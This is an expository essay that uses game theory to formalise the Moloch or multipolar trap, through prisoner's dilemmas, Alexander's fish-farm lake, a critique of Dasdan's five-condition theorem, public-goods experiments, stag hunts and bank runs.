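# Moloch traps in game theory: can the claim that everyone ends up worse off be made rigorous?

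## The claim about Moloch traps and the game theory needed to test it

A Moloch trap, or multipolar trap, is a situation in which several actors each do what is best for themselves and all end up with an outcome they like less than another that was available. Typically, two rival countries both arm, at great cost, and are no safer than if neither had. The name comes from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, published on his blog Slate Star Codex in July 2014. Alexander took it from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for whatever fills a civilisation with prisons and smokestacks. Alexander says that nobody believes in the demon, and he treats the system as if it were an agent to show how far it is from being one.

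"Multipolar" means that there are many decision-makers and none of them controls the rest. In nearly all of Alexander's examples, a better arrangement is easy to describe from a "god's-eye-view", but nobody within the system can bring it about. A single decision-maker in control of everything would not have this problem, but might well have others.

Alexander gives fourteen examples, ten of which involve intense competition: the prisoner's dilemma; dollar auctions, where someone can end up paying ten dollars for one dollar; fish farmers who pollute the lake they share; rats that breed until their island can support no more; firms in a cutthroat industry; families who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools; the spread of agriculture; arms races; cancer; and jurisdictions that cut taxes and regulations to attract business. In the other four (education, science, corporate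 welfare and the US Congress), Alexander thinks some outside force, usually social stigma, limits the competition, so the result is waste rather than ruin.

These examples vary widely, and Alexander tries twice to say what they have in common. After the tenth, he writes that once one agent gains an edge by sacrificing a common value, its competitors must sacrifice it too or be replaced by less scrupulous rivals. In the end all are equally competitive again but the value is gone, and "given insufficient coordination it's impossible to avoid" this outcome. After the fourteenth, he describes a competition for some good X in which competitors get the chance to give up something else for more X: "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Everyone's relative position stays about the same, everyone's absolute position is worse, and the process continues "until human ingenuity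 cannot possibly figure out a way to make things any worse".

These summaries do not fit all the examples. Jonah Wilberg, in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, points out that in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma nobody dies out and no process continues, and he takes the essay to be about evolution instead. But the trouble starts before one picks a model, because the summaries run together four claims:

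1. Stability: no actor can gain by changing course alone.
2. Pareto-inferiority: everybody would prefer some other available outcome.
3. Inevitability: the actors cannot settle anywhere better.
4. Continued descent: things keep getting worse until no further sacrifice is possible.

The short definition of Moloch on the online forum LessWrong includes the phrase "a bad Nash equilibrium", which covers stability and inferiority but not whether a better equilibrium exists. Alexander hedges the two bolder claims. He makes inevitability conditional on insufficient coordination, and he lists four things that have so far slowed the descent: spare resources, physical limits, competition that happens to reward what people value, and coordination. If "insufficient coordination" just means whatever failed to prevent the bad outcome, the inevitability claim is true by definition. To give it content, we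 have to specify what the actors can do, what they want, and which outcomes are stable given both.

### The definitions, on one prisoner's dilemma

Game theory requires exactly that list. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, defines a strategic game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Payoffs are numbers that represent those preferences. They need not be money, and in the basic version only their order matters. If a player prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, Osborne notes, the payoffs 3, 2, 1 describe those preferences as well as 100, 0, −2 do.

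New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* presents the standard example as a card game. Two players, Row and Column, each lay a card face down in front of a banker, either "cooperate" or "defect", and the banker pays them according to this table, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have traditional names: the temptation to defect alone (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S = 0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma.

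A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is the best reply in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning that it gives a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. Defecting is also dominant for Column. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument only requires that each player know their own payoffs, so Row does not need to know Column's.

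A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions, one per player, in which no player can gain by switching alone. In this game, if both players cooperate, either one gains 2 by switching. If only one cooperates, that player gains 1 by switching. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. So mutual defection is the only equilibrium, which is precisely what "stability" means in this game.

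The concept rests on some idealisation. Osborne assumes that players know from long experience how people in the other role behave, meet a different opponent each time, and treat each encounter in isolation. The model leaves out time, because everyone chooses once and for all. A strategic game can therefore express the stability claim but not a continued decline.

### Worse for everyone, and worse in total

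An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. The dominance is strict when the other outcome is better for everybody. An outcome that no feasible alternative dominates is Pareto-efficient. In the table, mutual cooperation strictly dominates mutual defection because both players get 3 instead of 1. If mutual cooperation gave Row 3 but Column only 1, it would dominate only weakly, because Column would do equally well under either outcome. Alexander says that everyone's absolute status is worse, so his claim requires strict dominance.

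"Everyone is worse off" and "the total is lower" are different claims, though people often move from the first to the second. When Row defects and Column cooperates, the total is 5, less than the 6 of mutual cooperation, but the outcome is Pareto-efficient because every other cell gives Row less than 5. Mutual defection is the only cell that another cell Pareto-dominates. Lowering the sucker's payoff from 0 to −8 preserves the order of the payoffs, and so the dilemma. The total when Row defects and Column cooperates then falls to −3, below the 2 of mutual defection, but that outcome is still efficient and mutual defection is still dominated. Having the lowest total is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome to be a trap. More fundamentally, if payoffs only rank outcomes, adding Row's number to Column's produces nothing meaningful, whereas the Pareto comparison holds under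 any relabelling that keeps each player's order.

Universal cooperation is not always the efficient benchmark either. Suppose payoffs measure how much players want things, so that averages make sense, and the temptation rises from 5 to 8. If both players independently cooperate with probability 3/4, each can expect 3.25, more than the 3 they get from cooperating for certain. To rule this out, the reward must be at least the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. The original table meets this condition, since 3 is more than 2.5.

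A stable outcome need not be worse for everyone than some other outcome, so a trap needs the Pareto condition as a separate requirement. The post *Moloch games*, an earlier attempt to formalise the whole idea, lacks this condition. It applies the name to potential games, in which one function over outcomes tracks every player's gain or loss from a change in their own action. For the table above, such a function can take the value −3 at mutual cooperation, −1 at the lopsided cells and 0 at mutual defection. Players who pursue their own payoffs move towards its peak, as if "Moloch" wanted them there. But, as a reader objected in the comments, nothing in the definition requires the players to dislike where they end up. If the payoff of mutual defection rises from 1 to 5, the function still peaks there, but neither player could do better at any other outcome.

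### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma is a slightly misleading main example of a Moloch trap because it has only one equilibrium. In a game with a single equilibrium, the claim that players can get stuck in a bad outcome is equivalent to the claim that they can get stuck only in a bad outcome, but in most other games the two claims differ.

Arms races, the eighth of Alexander's examples, show how little it takes to pull them apart. Osborne models an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma on the assumption that each country likes best of all to have the bombs alone. He then points out that a country may not want this: bombs are expensive, and a country whose rival has none may prefer to do without. For that case he gives a different table, a variant of the stag hunt (a game in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts):

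| | Column refrains | Column arms |
|---|---|---|
| Row refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Row arms | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change from the card game is that the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2. Mutual armament is still an equilibrium, since a country that disarms alone drops from 1 to 0, and it is still strictly worse for both countries than mutual restraint. But mutual restraint is now an equilibrium too, because a country that arms alone gets 2 instead of 3. (In a third equilibrium, each country decides by tossing a fair coin and has an expected payoff of 1.5.) An observer who saw two heavily armed countries, each afraid to disarm first and each wishing that both would, could not tell from this which of the two games they were playing.

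The weaker reading of a trap, the some-equilibrium claim, is that at least one equilibrium of the game is Pareto-dominated. The stronger reading, the every-equilibrium claim, is that every equilibrium is. The games in both tables satisfy the weaker claim, but only the prisoner's dilemma satisfies the stronger one, which must hold for the trap to be inevitable.

Alexander's most vivid illustration supports only the weaker version of the claim. Before his list of fourteen examples, he imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anyone who disobeys, speaks out or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates this arrangement, yet it is stable. But universal disobedience is also an equilibrium if one zealot cannot kill the whole country, because once everyone has stopped, nobody has a reason to start again.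 The story therefore shows that a universally hated arrangement can persist, but not that it had to arise or has to last.

Larger groups raise the same issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an electorate of 25 people who all want a proposal to pass but would rather not bother to vote. The proposal needs 13 votes to pass. If nobody else votes, one person's vote can't change the result, so universal abstention is an equilibrium. If exactly 13 people vote, none of them can stay home without defeating the proposal, and a fourteenth vote would add nothing, so that is also an equilibrium, and an efficient one. The example therefore doesn't support the same conclusion as a prisoner's dilemma, though it sounds like one with more people.

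A bad outcome can also be inevitable without a dominant action. Suppose the players of the original card game have a third option, to sit out, which gives both of them 2 whenever either one takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this kind of game an "optional" prisoner's dilemma. Defection is no longer dominant, because sitting out is the better reply to a defector, and for the same reason mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Yet every equilibrium of the new game gives each player 2, which is more than they would get from mutual defection but less than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

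### Dominated by what?

A second ambiguity in "everyone would prefer something else" is whether "something else" means any feasible outcome or only another equilibrium. Mutual restraint in the arms table is another equilibrium, so being stuck at mutual armament is a coordination failure in the strict economic sense. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is feasible but is not an equilibrium, since either player could gain 2 by defecting.

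A short argument connects the two ambiguities. In any game with finitely many players and actions, take the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. If another equilibrium dominated it, that equilibrium would give somebody more and nobody less, so its total would be higher, which is impossible. So there is always at least one equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates. (The total is used only for this proof, not as a measure of welfare.) Nobody can therefore establish the every-equilibrium claim by comparing equilibria only with each other. Anyone who makes the claim has to compare at least one equilibrium with an outcome that some player would want to abandon.

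This is why proving one version does not prove another. Finding one bad equilibrium proves the some-equilibrium claim, even if the game also has good ones. The every-equilibrium claim is false if the game has even one efficient equilibrium, whether or not players would ever reach it.

The remedies also differ. In the shock country, it would be enough if, in Alexander's words, "everyone agrees to stop doing this at once", because no one would then want to restart. LessWrong's own example, in which scientists spend ever more time on grant applications just to keep up with one another, is harder to fix. If they all promised to cap that time, each would have a reason to break the promise.

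## When the harmful choice is best whatever the others do

The scientists who race for grants are in a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, a review written for psychologists, defines such games by two properties:

1. Each individual gets a higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the others do.
2. Everyone gets a higher payoff if all cooperate than if all defect.

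Dawes sees this pattern in many situations. People who cycle during a pollution alert still breathe the drivers' exhaust. A soldier in a large battle is better off taking no chances, whatever his comrades do, but if nobody takes chances, the result is a rout. Untenured professors do best to publish every article they can, however mediocre, until everyone expects a good job candidate to have ten or fifteen articles.

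Suppose all n players are in the same position. Let c(m) be a player's payoff from cooperating, and d(m) the payoff from defecting, when m of the other players cooperate. The definition requires that d(m) > c(m) for every m from 0 to n − 1, and that c(n − 1) > d(0).

It takes only a few lines to prove that universal defection is the only equilibrium. Take any outcome in which at least one player cooperates. That player would get more by defecting, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. This leaves universal defection, where anyone who switched to cooperating would get less, so it is an equilibrium. By the second property, everyone would prefer universal cooperation. (Randomising doesn't help, because a player who cooperates with some probability gains by defecting with that probability instead.)

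So the every-equilibrium claim is true of all social dilemmas, however many players there are. This can happen even when nobody is confused or short-sighted, because players who foresee the outcome still have no reason to change course alone.

The second property is easy to overlook. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons describes a herdsman who gains the full value of an extra animal, +1, but shares the cost of overgrazing with all the other herdsmen, so his own part is a fraction of −1. Dawes points out in a footnote that this is a dilemma only if the total harm is greater than 1. Suppose a pasture supports ten bulls weighing 1,000 pounds each, but an eleventh would bring them all down to 900. A herdsman who owns one bull and adds another then has 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, while the pasture supports 9,900 pounds instead of 10,000. If the harm were smaller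 than the gain, the herdsman would be just as tempted, but it would be much less clear that anyone should regret the extra animal.

### Alexander's fish farms

Alexander's third example includes numbers, so we can check it. A thousand fish farms, each with a different owner, share a lake. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, including the one that produces it, $1 a month. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs the owner $300 a month.

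Suppose m of the other 999 farms have filters. If an owner has no filter, 1,000 − m farms pollute the lake, including their own, so the owner earns 1,000 − (1,000 − m) = m dollars. If the owner has a filter, one fewer farm pollutes the lake, but the owner pays $300 and so earns m − 299 dollars.

| Other farms with filters | Profit without a filter | Profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$299 |
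| 300 | $300 | $1 |
| 600 | $600 | $301 |
| 999 | $999 | $700 |

The gap is $299 in every row because a filter costs its owner $300 and saves that owner $1, so going without is dominant. But the owners all earn nothing if nobody filters, compared with $700 each if everyone does. Both of Dawes's properties hold, so universal pollution is the only equilibrium. Alexander's other figures are also right. If one owner disconnects the filter while everyone else keeps theirs, that owner earns $999 and the others earn $699 each.

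Each filter costs $300 a month and saves each of the thousand farms $1, so it adds $700 to the lake's total profit. With no filters, the owners together forgo $700,000 a month.

### How many filters are enough

Some outcomes in which only part of the group filters also beat universal pollution. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, defines the n-player prisoner's dilemma a little more narrowly than Dawes. Everybody has the same payoffs, and each person is better off the more others cooperate. The definition also includes a number k, the size of the smallest group whose members do better by cooperating, even if nobody else does, than they would if everyone defected.

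If K fish farms filter, each of them earns K − 300 dollars. If every farm pollutes, they all earn nothing, so filtering benefits the group that does it once K exceeds 300, which makes k equal to 301. At that point the 301 owners with filters earn $1 each and the 699 without earn $301 each. The owners with filters may well resent the free riders, as Schelling says, but they are still better off than if everyone had polluted. Any number of filters from 301 to 1,000 is strictly better for everybody than none. None of these outcomes is an equilibrium, though, because each owner with a filter can gain $299 by disconnecting it.

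The number 301 is also the fewest farms a company can own and still gain by filtering whatever its rivals do. Each filter costs $300 and saves the company that installs it $1 for every farm the company owns, because cleaner water helps all of its farms. If four companies own 250 farms each, a filter saves its buyer only $250, so they all pollute and earn nothing, though universal filtering would pay them $700 a farm. But if three companies own about 333 farms each, filtering is dominant for all of them and the trap disappears. Having many decision-makers matters in this example only because it splits the benefit of each filter into shares smaller than its cost.

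The size of the lake matters too. With 250 independent farms instead of 1,000, each earns $750 if nobody filters and $700 if everybody does. An owner still gains $299 by going without a filter, but now there is nothing to regret. Schelling makes the same point with graphs: a payoff structure that produces a dilemma in one population may produce none in a smaller one. In a larger population it may produce two equilibria, if cooperating becomes more attractive as more people do it. (That can't happen on Alexander's lake, where the gap is always $299.)

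The story also assumes that no new farms open. Suppose instead that newcomers without filters keep arriving as long as they can make a profit. They will stop only when the lake has 1,000 unfiltered farms, regardless of how many filtered ones it has, and each filtered farm will then be losing $300 a month. No group of owners, however large, can then benefit from filtering. Schelling similarly says that restraint by any number of whalers is pointless if enough others hunt without limit. Even a binding agreement among all the original farm owners would fail unless they could keep newcomers out.

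The obvious remedy is to change the payoffs. A fine of more than $299 a month for going without a filter makes filtering dominant, and then, as Dawes says, there is no longer a social dilemma. But somebody has to pay for inspection, and Dawes warns that rewards and coercion can cost more than a society gains from cooperation. Universal filtering is worth $700 a farm, so if inspection costs more than that per farm, the owners are better off leaving the lake polluted. Inspectors also miss some unfiltered farms. If they catch one with probability p and the fine is F, an owner who cares about average profit will filter only if pF is more than $299. With a fine of $1,000, inspectors have to catch about 30% of unfiltered farms every month.

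### Two conditions or five

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, sets out to turn the strong claim about Moloch traps into a general theorem. This is a preliminary working paper about working hours and the governance of AI. Dasdan, its only author, discloses that he wrote it with help from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. It names five conditions as necessary and sufficient for what Dasdan calls a structural tragedy:

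- Several players: two or more independent decision-makers, none of whom can solve the problem alone.
- Externalities: each player either cooperates or defects, and defecting harms others.
- Dominance: each player gets more by defecting, whatever the others do.
- Pareto-inefficiency: every player prefers universal cooperation to universal defection.
- Enforcement difficulty: structural barriers prevent effective coordination, for example because there is no central authority or because nobody can verify what others do.

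Dasdan claims that, for a game with several players and externalities, the other three conditions hold if and only if four things are true: universal defection is the only equilibrium, it is stable against a change by any one player, it is worse for everyone than universal cooperation, and it persists unless there is radical structural change.

Dominance and Pareto-inefficiency are Dawes's two properties, and the short proof above derives everything from them except persistence. Persistence isn't a separate result, because every equilibrium is stable in this sense.

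We also need not assume several players or externalities, because both follow from the other assumptions. Each player prefers defecting while the others cooperate to universal cooperation, by dominance, and prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, by Pareto-inefficiency. A player who defects therefore does better when the others cooperate than when they defect, so there must be other players whose choices affect the defector's outcome. The proof also works for any number of options, as long as defecting beats every alternative.

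Enforcement difficulty has a more serious problem, which is that it refers to nothing in Dasdan's formal game. The game consists of players, actions and payoffs, with no authority, monitoring or agreements. It also doesn't include time, so it can't represent whether anything persists.

To prove persistence, Dasdan argues that the barriers prevent enforcement and that any agreement would collapse without it. But the condition was already that barriers prevent effective coordination, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Dasdan later adds that the condition must be read as implying barriers high enough to rule out the known solutions. On that reading the claim can never be wrong, because any remedy that worked would only show that the barriers weren't high enough.

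Dasdan also argues that cooperation can't last because the conditions of the folk theorem, a result about patient players in repeated games, do not hold. But those conditions are sufficient for cooperation, so their failure doesn't prove that cooperation is impossible.

The model could include enforcement. On Alexander's lake, difficult enforcement could mean that pF is below $299, or that inspection costs more than $700 a farm. The first assumption implies that fines won't make the owners filter, and the second implies that fines aren't worth having. Neither rules out other solutions. Merging the farms into three companies would still solve the problem without any inspectors.

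The necessity claim fails even without these difficulties. Dasdan argues that if defecting isn't dominant for everyone, there could be several equilibria, including universal cooperation, and concludes that a tragedy requires dominance. But "could be" isn't enough. Consider this game, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
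| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gets more by defecting, whatever Column does. If Row cooperates, Column gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting, but if Row defects, Column gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Column therefore has no dominant action, and Dasdan's dominance condition fails. Since Row will defect, Column will too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Defecting also always harms the other player, so the example meets the externality condition.

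The example is quite realistic. Column would keep a bargain if the other side kept it, and Row wouldn't. One player like Row is enough to leave both worse off. The same can happen in a large group. Suppose 999 of the fish farmers value belonging to a complete pact at $400 a month, so that each would filter if all the others did, but the last farmer cares only about profit. The last farmer will pollute, which leaves the pact incomplete. The other 999 then no longer get the $400 benefit, and each gains the usual $299 by polluting, so they pollute too. Universal pollution is again the only equilibrium, even though only one farmer in a thousand was bound to pollute.

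Players need to know more in this version of the trap than in a prisoner's dilemma. Column defects because of what Row is going to do, so Column has to know something about Row's payoffs.

Schelling had already shown in 1973 that everyone can end up worse off even when the harmful choice isn't dominant. In one of his cases, a person does better by cooperating when few others do, but better by not cooperating when enough others do. Some people cooperate at the only stable outcome, but everyone would be better off if more did. Schelling saw the general problem as any inefficient outcome that people reach by acting separately, and called the n-player prisoner's dilemma "a special, but not very special, subclass" of the cases that need enforcement.

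Dasdan checks the five conditions against ten cases, from overgrazing to antibiotic resistance, and reports that every case meets all of them. However, bank runs fail the dominance condition. Dasdan says that each depositor gains by withdrawing if others might withdraw, but dominance requires withdrawing to be the better choice even when nobody else does it. A depositor at a bank in no danger does better to leave the money there. A bank run is therefore one of two equilibria, and in the other, depositors keep their money in the bank.

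Hockey helmets, another of the ten, are less clear. Schelling took the example from a 1969 *Newsweek* story about why players went bareheaded even after one of them, Teddy Green, suffered a serious head injury. Some players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. If avoiding that disadvantage mattered more to them than the risk of injury, going without a helmet would be dominant. Others feared ridicule. One said he went without "because the other guys don't" wear one, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. If ridicule is the problem, it goes away once everyone wears a helmet, and then nobody has a reason to take theirs off. We can't tell which game the players were in without knowing what each of them would do if all the others wore helmets.

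### When people cooperate anyway

One can also accept the proof but deny that it describes people. In a reply to Alexander, the blogger Nintil argues that people often solve prisoner's dilemmas. Even actual prisoners do, and friends and relatives cooperate because they care about each other and expect the same in return. Nintil adds that most real interactions are repeated, which is a separate argument because repetition changes the game. Nintil thinks Alexander is too pessimistic, partly because he seems to assume "100% selfish behaviour", and suggests that lowering this to 95% might be enough.

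On Alexander's lake, 95% is nowhere near enough. If it means that each owner values a dollar earned by another farm at five cents, an owner values the $999 that one filter saves the other farms at about $50, but the filter costs the owner a net $299. Owners would have to value a dollar of someone else's profit at about 30 cents to filter regardless of what the others do. If it instead means that 5% of the owners filter on principle, the lake has only 50 filters, and 301 are needed before owners who filter make a profit. Each of those 50 owners loses $250 a month, while everyone else earns $50. Nintil probably didn't mean the figure so literally, but the amount of unselfishness needed depends on the payoffs and can be large.

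The stronger part of the objection is about what counts as a payoff. Dawes distinguishes the external payoffs of a situation, such as money or security, from the utilities that determine what people do. Many people wouldn't rob a bank even if they were certain to get away with it. Few would take $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend if they could have $498 each. A situation can therefore be a social dilemma in money without being one for the people in it, since they also care about others, social norms and their own conscience. They may then cooperate without contradicting the theorem, because its first assumption doesn't hold for them.

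The drawback of this defence of the theorem is that if payoffs include everything the players care about, anybody who knowingly cooperates can't have been in a social dilemma, because cooperating in one means choosing what one likes less. Schelling concedes in a footnote that, in a tautological sense, a choice that people made was not dominated. An analyst who infers the payoffs from the choices can never be wrong, but also can't predict anything. To say that a real situation is a social dilemma, one needs evidence of people's preferences other than the choice in question.

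Economists have looked for such evidence in public-goods experiments. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round, exchangeable for money. They could keep their tokens or contribute them to a common project, and each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 on each token, while the group gains 0.6. If nobody contributes, each person ends the round with 20 tokens, and if everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32. If one person keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, that person ends with 44 and the others with 24.

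Measured in tokens, this is a social dilemma. Schelling's k is 3 here, since two full contributors on their own would end up with 16 tokens each and three with 24. Subjects who cared only about tokens would contribute nothing in any round. When Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round, so that people had little reason to build a reputation, subjects still contributed an average of slightly under a fifth of their tokens over ten rounds, though contributions fell as the rounds went on.

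Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute a decline like this to what they call imperfect conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do but want to contribute a little less than the others. This explains the decline better than the idea that people are selfish and slow to understand the game. To measure preferences separately from the later rounds of play, they first asked subjects how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, and many answered as imperfect conditional cooperators would.

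That is enough to produce the decline. If everybody contributes four-fifths of what the others gave on average in the previous round, a group that starts at 15 tokens each is down to 12 in the second round and about 2 in the tenth. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that universal free riding is very likely in the end, even though most people aren't selfish. Nintil's objection is right about people's motives, but these motives don't necessarily lead to a better outcome.

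People behave quite differently when they can punish each other. In a second version of their experiment, Fehr and Gächter let subjects see each other's contributions and then pay to give each other punishment points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for that round by a tenth. Someone who cared only about tokens would never punish a stranger, because punishing costs tokens and earns none. If everyone were like that, nobody would fear punishment, and contributions would still be zero.

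Subjects punished free riders heavily, although they gained nothing material by it. Fehr and Gächter (1999) report in the working-paper version that the further someone's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them. Average contributions rose to somewhat more than half of the tokens when groups were reshuffled, and came close to the maximum when the same four people stayed together.

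People are also willing to punish outside public-goods games. Fehr and Gächter (1998) review experiments on bargaining, trust and gift exchange, and find that a large fraction of people will pay to reward kind acts and punish hostile ones. Most of these experiments were anonymous, and in some even the experimenter couldn't see what each person had chosen.

Punishers change the incentives of selfish people too. Somebody who free rides on three full contributors earns 44 tokens, instead of the 32 they would earn by contributing everything. If each of the three then spends one token on a punishment point, the free rider loses 30% of the 44 tokens and ends up with 30.8, which is less than 32. So a player who cares only about money, but expects the other three to punish, should contribute.

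Social preferences do not necessarily remove the trap. If both players in the original card game feel bad enough about exploiting a cooperator to lower the temptation payoff by 3, from 5 to 2, the game becomes Osborne's variant of the arms race, and only the some-equilibrium claim is still true. If only one player has such scruples, the game has the same structure as the counterexample to Dasdan's theorem, and mutual defection is again the only equilibrium.

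Decent motives therefore do the most good when people can expect others to share them. Dawes similarly concluded from earlier experiments that people in a social dilemma need to think about its nature, so that moral concerns can influence them, and need some reason to believe that the others won't defect.

Punishment also depends on expectations, since people punish those who contribute less than is usual in their group. Where contributing nothing is usual, they have no reason to punish someone who does so. The same four people, with the same preferences and the same power to punish, might settle on contributing everything or on contributing nothing.

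## When a better equilibrium exists but is not reached

Economists call it a coordination failure when a group could settle on either contributing everything or contributing nothing, and settles on nothing. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, use the term for an economy stuck at an equilibrium with little activity even though a better one exists. Players in a coordination failure would cooperate if they were certain that the others would. The prisoner's dilemma is not a coordination failure, because both players would defect even with that certainty.

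The usual example is the stag hunt, which Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, traces to a passage by Rousseau from 1755. Two hunters decide separately whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
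| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Column hunts stag, Row gets 4 from stag and 3 from hare. If Column hunts hare, Row gets nothing from stag and 3 from hare. Each hunter wants to do whatever the other does, so both hunting stag is an equilibrium and so is both hunting hare. (In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and can expect 3.)

In the stag hunt, some equilibrium is worse for everyone than another possible outcome, because both hunters get 3 when they both hunt hare and would get 4 if they both hunted stag. But this isn't true of every equilibrium, because hunting stag together is also an equilibrium and no outcome gives either hunter more than 4.

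Talk should help the players more in this game than in Osborne's second arms race. A hunter who plans to go after hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, and so gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag. A country that plans to arm gets 2 if its rival refrains and 1 if its rival arms, so it would promise restraint whatever it planned to do.

### What makes several equilibria possible

Cooper and John distinguish spillovers from strategic complementarity. A game has spillovers if one player's action affects the payoffs of others. It has strategic complementarity if a player's best action rises when the others raise theirs. The stag hunt has both, but Alexander's lake has only spillovers, since the net cost of a filter to its owner is the same however many others have one.

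Complementarity allows several equilibria. Suppose everybody chooses the same level of effort. This is an equilibrium if that level is each person's best reply to the others choosing it. On a graph of best replies, these equilibria are the points where the curve meets the 45-degree line. A continuous curve that meets the line, falls below it and meets it again must somewhere rise at least as steeply as the line. Cooper and John therefore conclude that some complementarity is necessary for several equilibria but not enough, because at some point people must respond to extra effort by others with at least as much extra effort of their own.

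Everyone prefers the equilibrium with the most effort if each player's effort benefits the others, and the one with the least if it harms them, as building weapons does.

Cooper and John also show that when payoffs change smoothly with effort, even the best of these equilibria is inefficient. At an equilibrium, each person has chosen the effort that is best for them, so raising it slightly barely lowers their own payoff but benefits everyone else. If everyone raised their effort slightly, they would all gain. An economy can therefore be in a coordination failure even when every equilibrium, including the best one, leaves everyone worse off than they could be.

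A small example has the same feature. Two firms each choose low, medium or high output, and this table gives a firm's profit for each choice it and the other firm can make:

| | Other chooses low | Other chooses medium | Other chooses high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| High | −1 | 2 | 4 |

Both firms choosing low is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing medium. Two firms stuck at low are in a coordination failure, because they could move to medium together and would then stay there. Both would earn even more at high, but each could then gain 1 by dropping back to medium, so the choice between medium and high is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If each firm is confident that the other will move to medium, both can raise their payoff from 1 to 3, but they would need some way to enforce a deal to reach 4.

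### Bank runs

Bank runs fail Dasdan's dominance condition and are more like a stag hunt with many players than a social dilemma. *Complementarities and Coordination* (Angeletos, 2004) puts the self-fulfilling runs in Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model first on its list of coordination games in macroeconomics. In that model, a bank takes deposits that people can withdraw at any time and invests them in assets that pay well later but poorly if sold early.

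Suppose ten people deposit $100 each, and the bank puts the $1,000 into a project that will be worth $1,200 next year but would fetch only $600 today. Depositors who withdraw now get $100 each until the money runs out. Those who wait share whatever the rest of the project is worth next year.

| Others who withdraw | Payoff from waiting | Average payoff from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120 | $100 |
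| 1 | $111 | $100 |
| 2 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | $86 | $100 |
| 5 | $40 | $100 |
| 9 | $0 | $60 |

A depositor does best to wait if everyone else waits, but to withdraw if three or more others withdraw. The only equilibria in which depositors don't randomise are everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing. In a full run, which can happen even when nothing is wrong with the project, the first six people in the queue get $100 each and the last four get nothing. Everyone would have got $120 if they had all waited, so the run is strictly Pareto-dominated.

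The remedy can be cheap. If the government guarantees at least $101 to anyone who waits, waiting becomes the better choice no matter how many others withdraw. Everyone then waits, the bank pays them $120 each, and the government pays nothing. By contrast, fines on Alexander's lake work only as long as somebody keeps inspecting the farms.

### Which equilibrium should we expect?

Knowing that a game has a bad equilibrium doesn't tell us whether players will end up there. In the stag hunt, both hunters know that catching the stag together is the best outcome, but going after it is worthwhile only for a hunter who thinks the other will do so with a probability of at least 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so considers both actions equally likely, expects a payoff of 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

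In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an action is risk-dominant if it is the best reply when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. Lecture slides from MIT include a test that also works when the players' payoffs differ. For each equilibrium, the test multiplies the losses that the two players would each suffer by being the only one to deviate, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter who alone abandons the stag loses 1, so the product for hunting stag is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who alone abandons the hare loses 3, so the product for hunting hare is 3 × 3 = 9. Hunting hare is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium.

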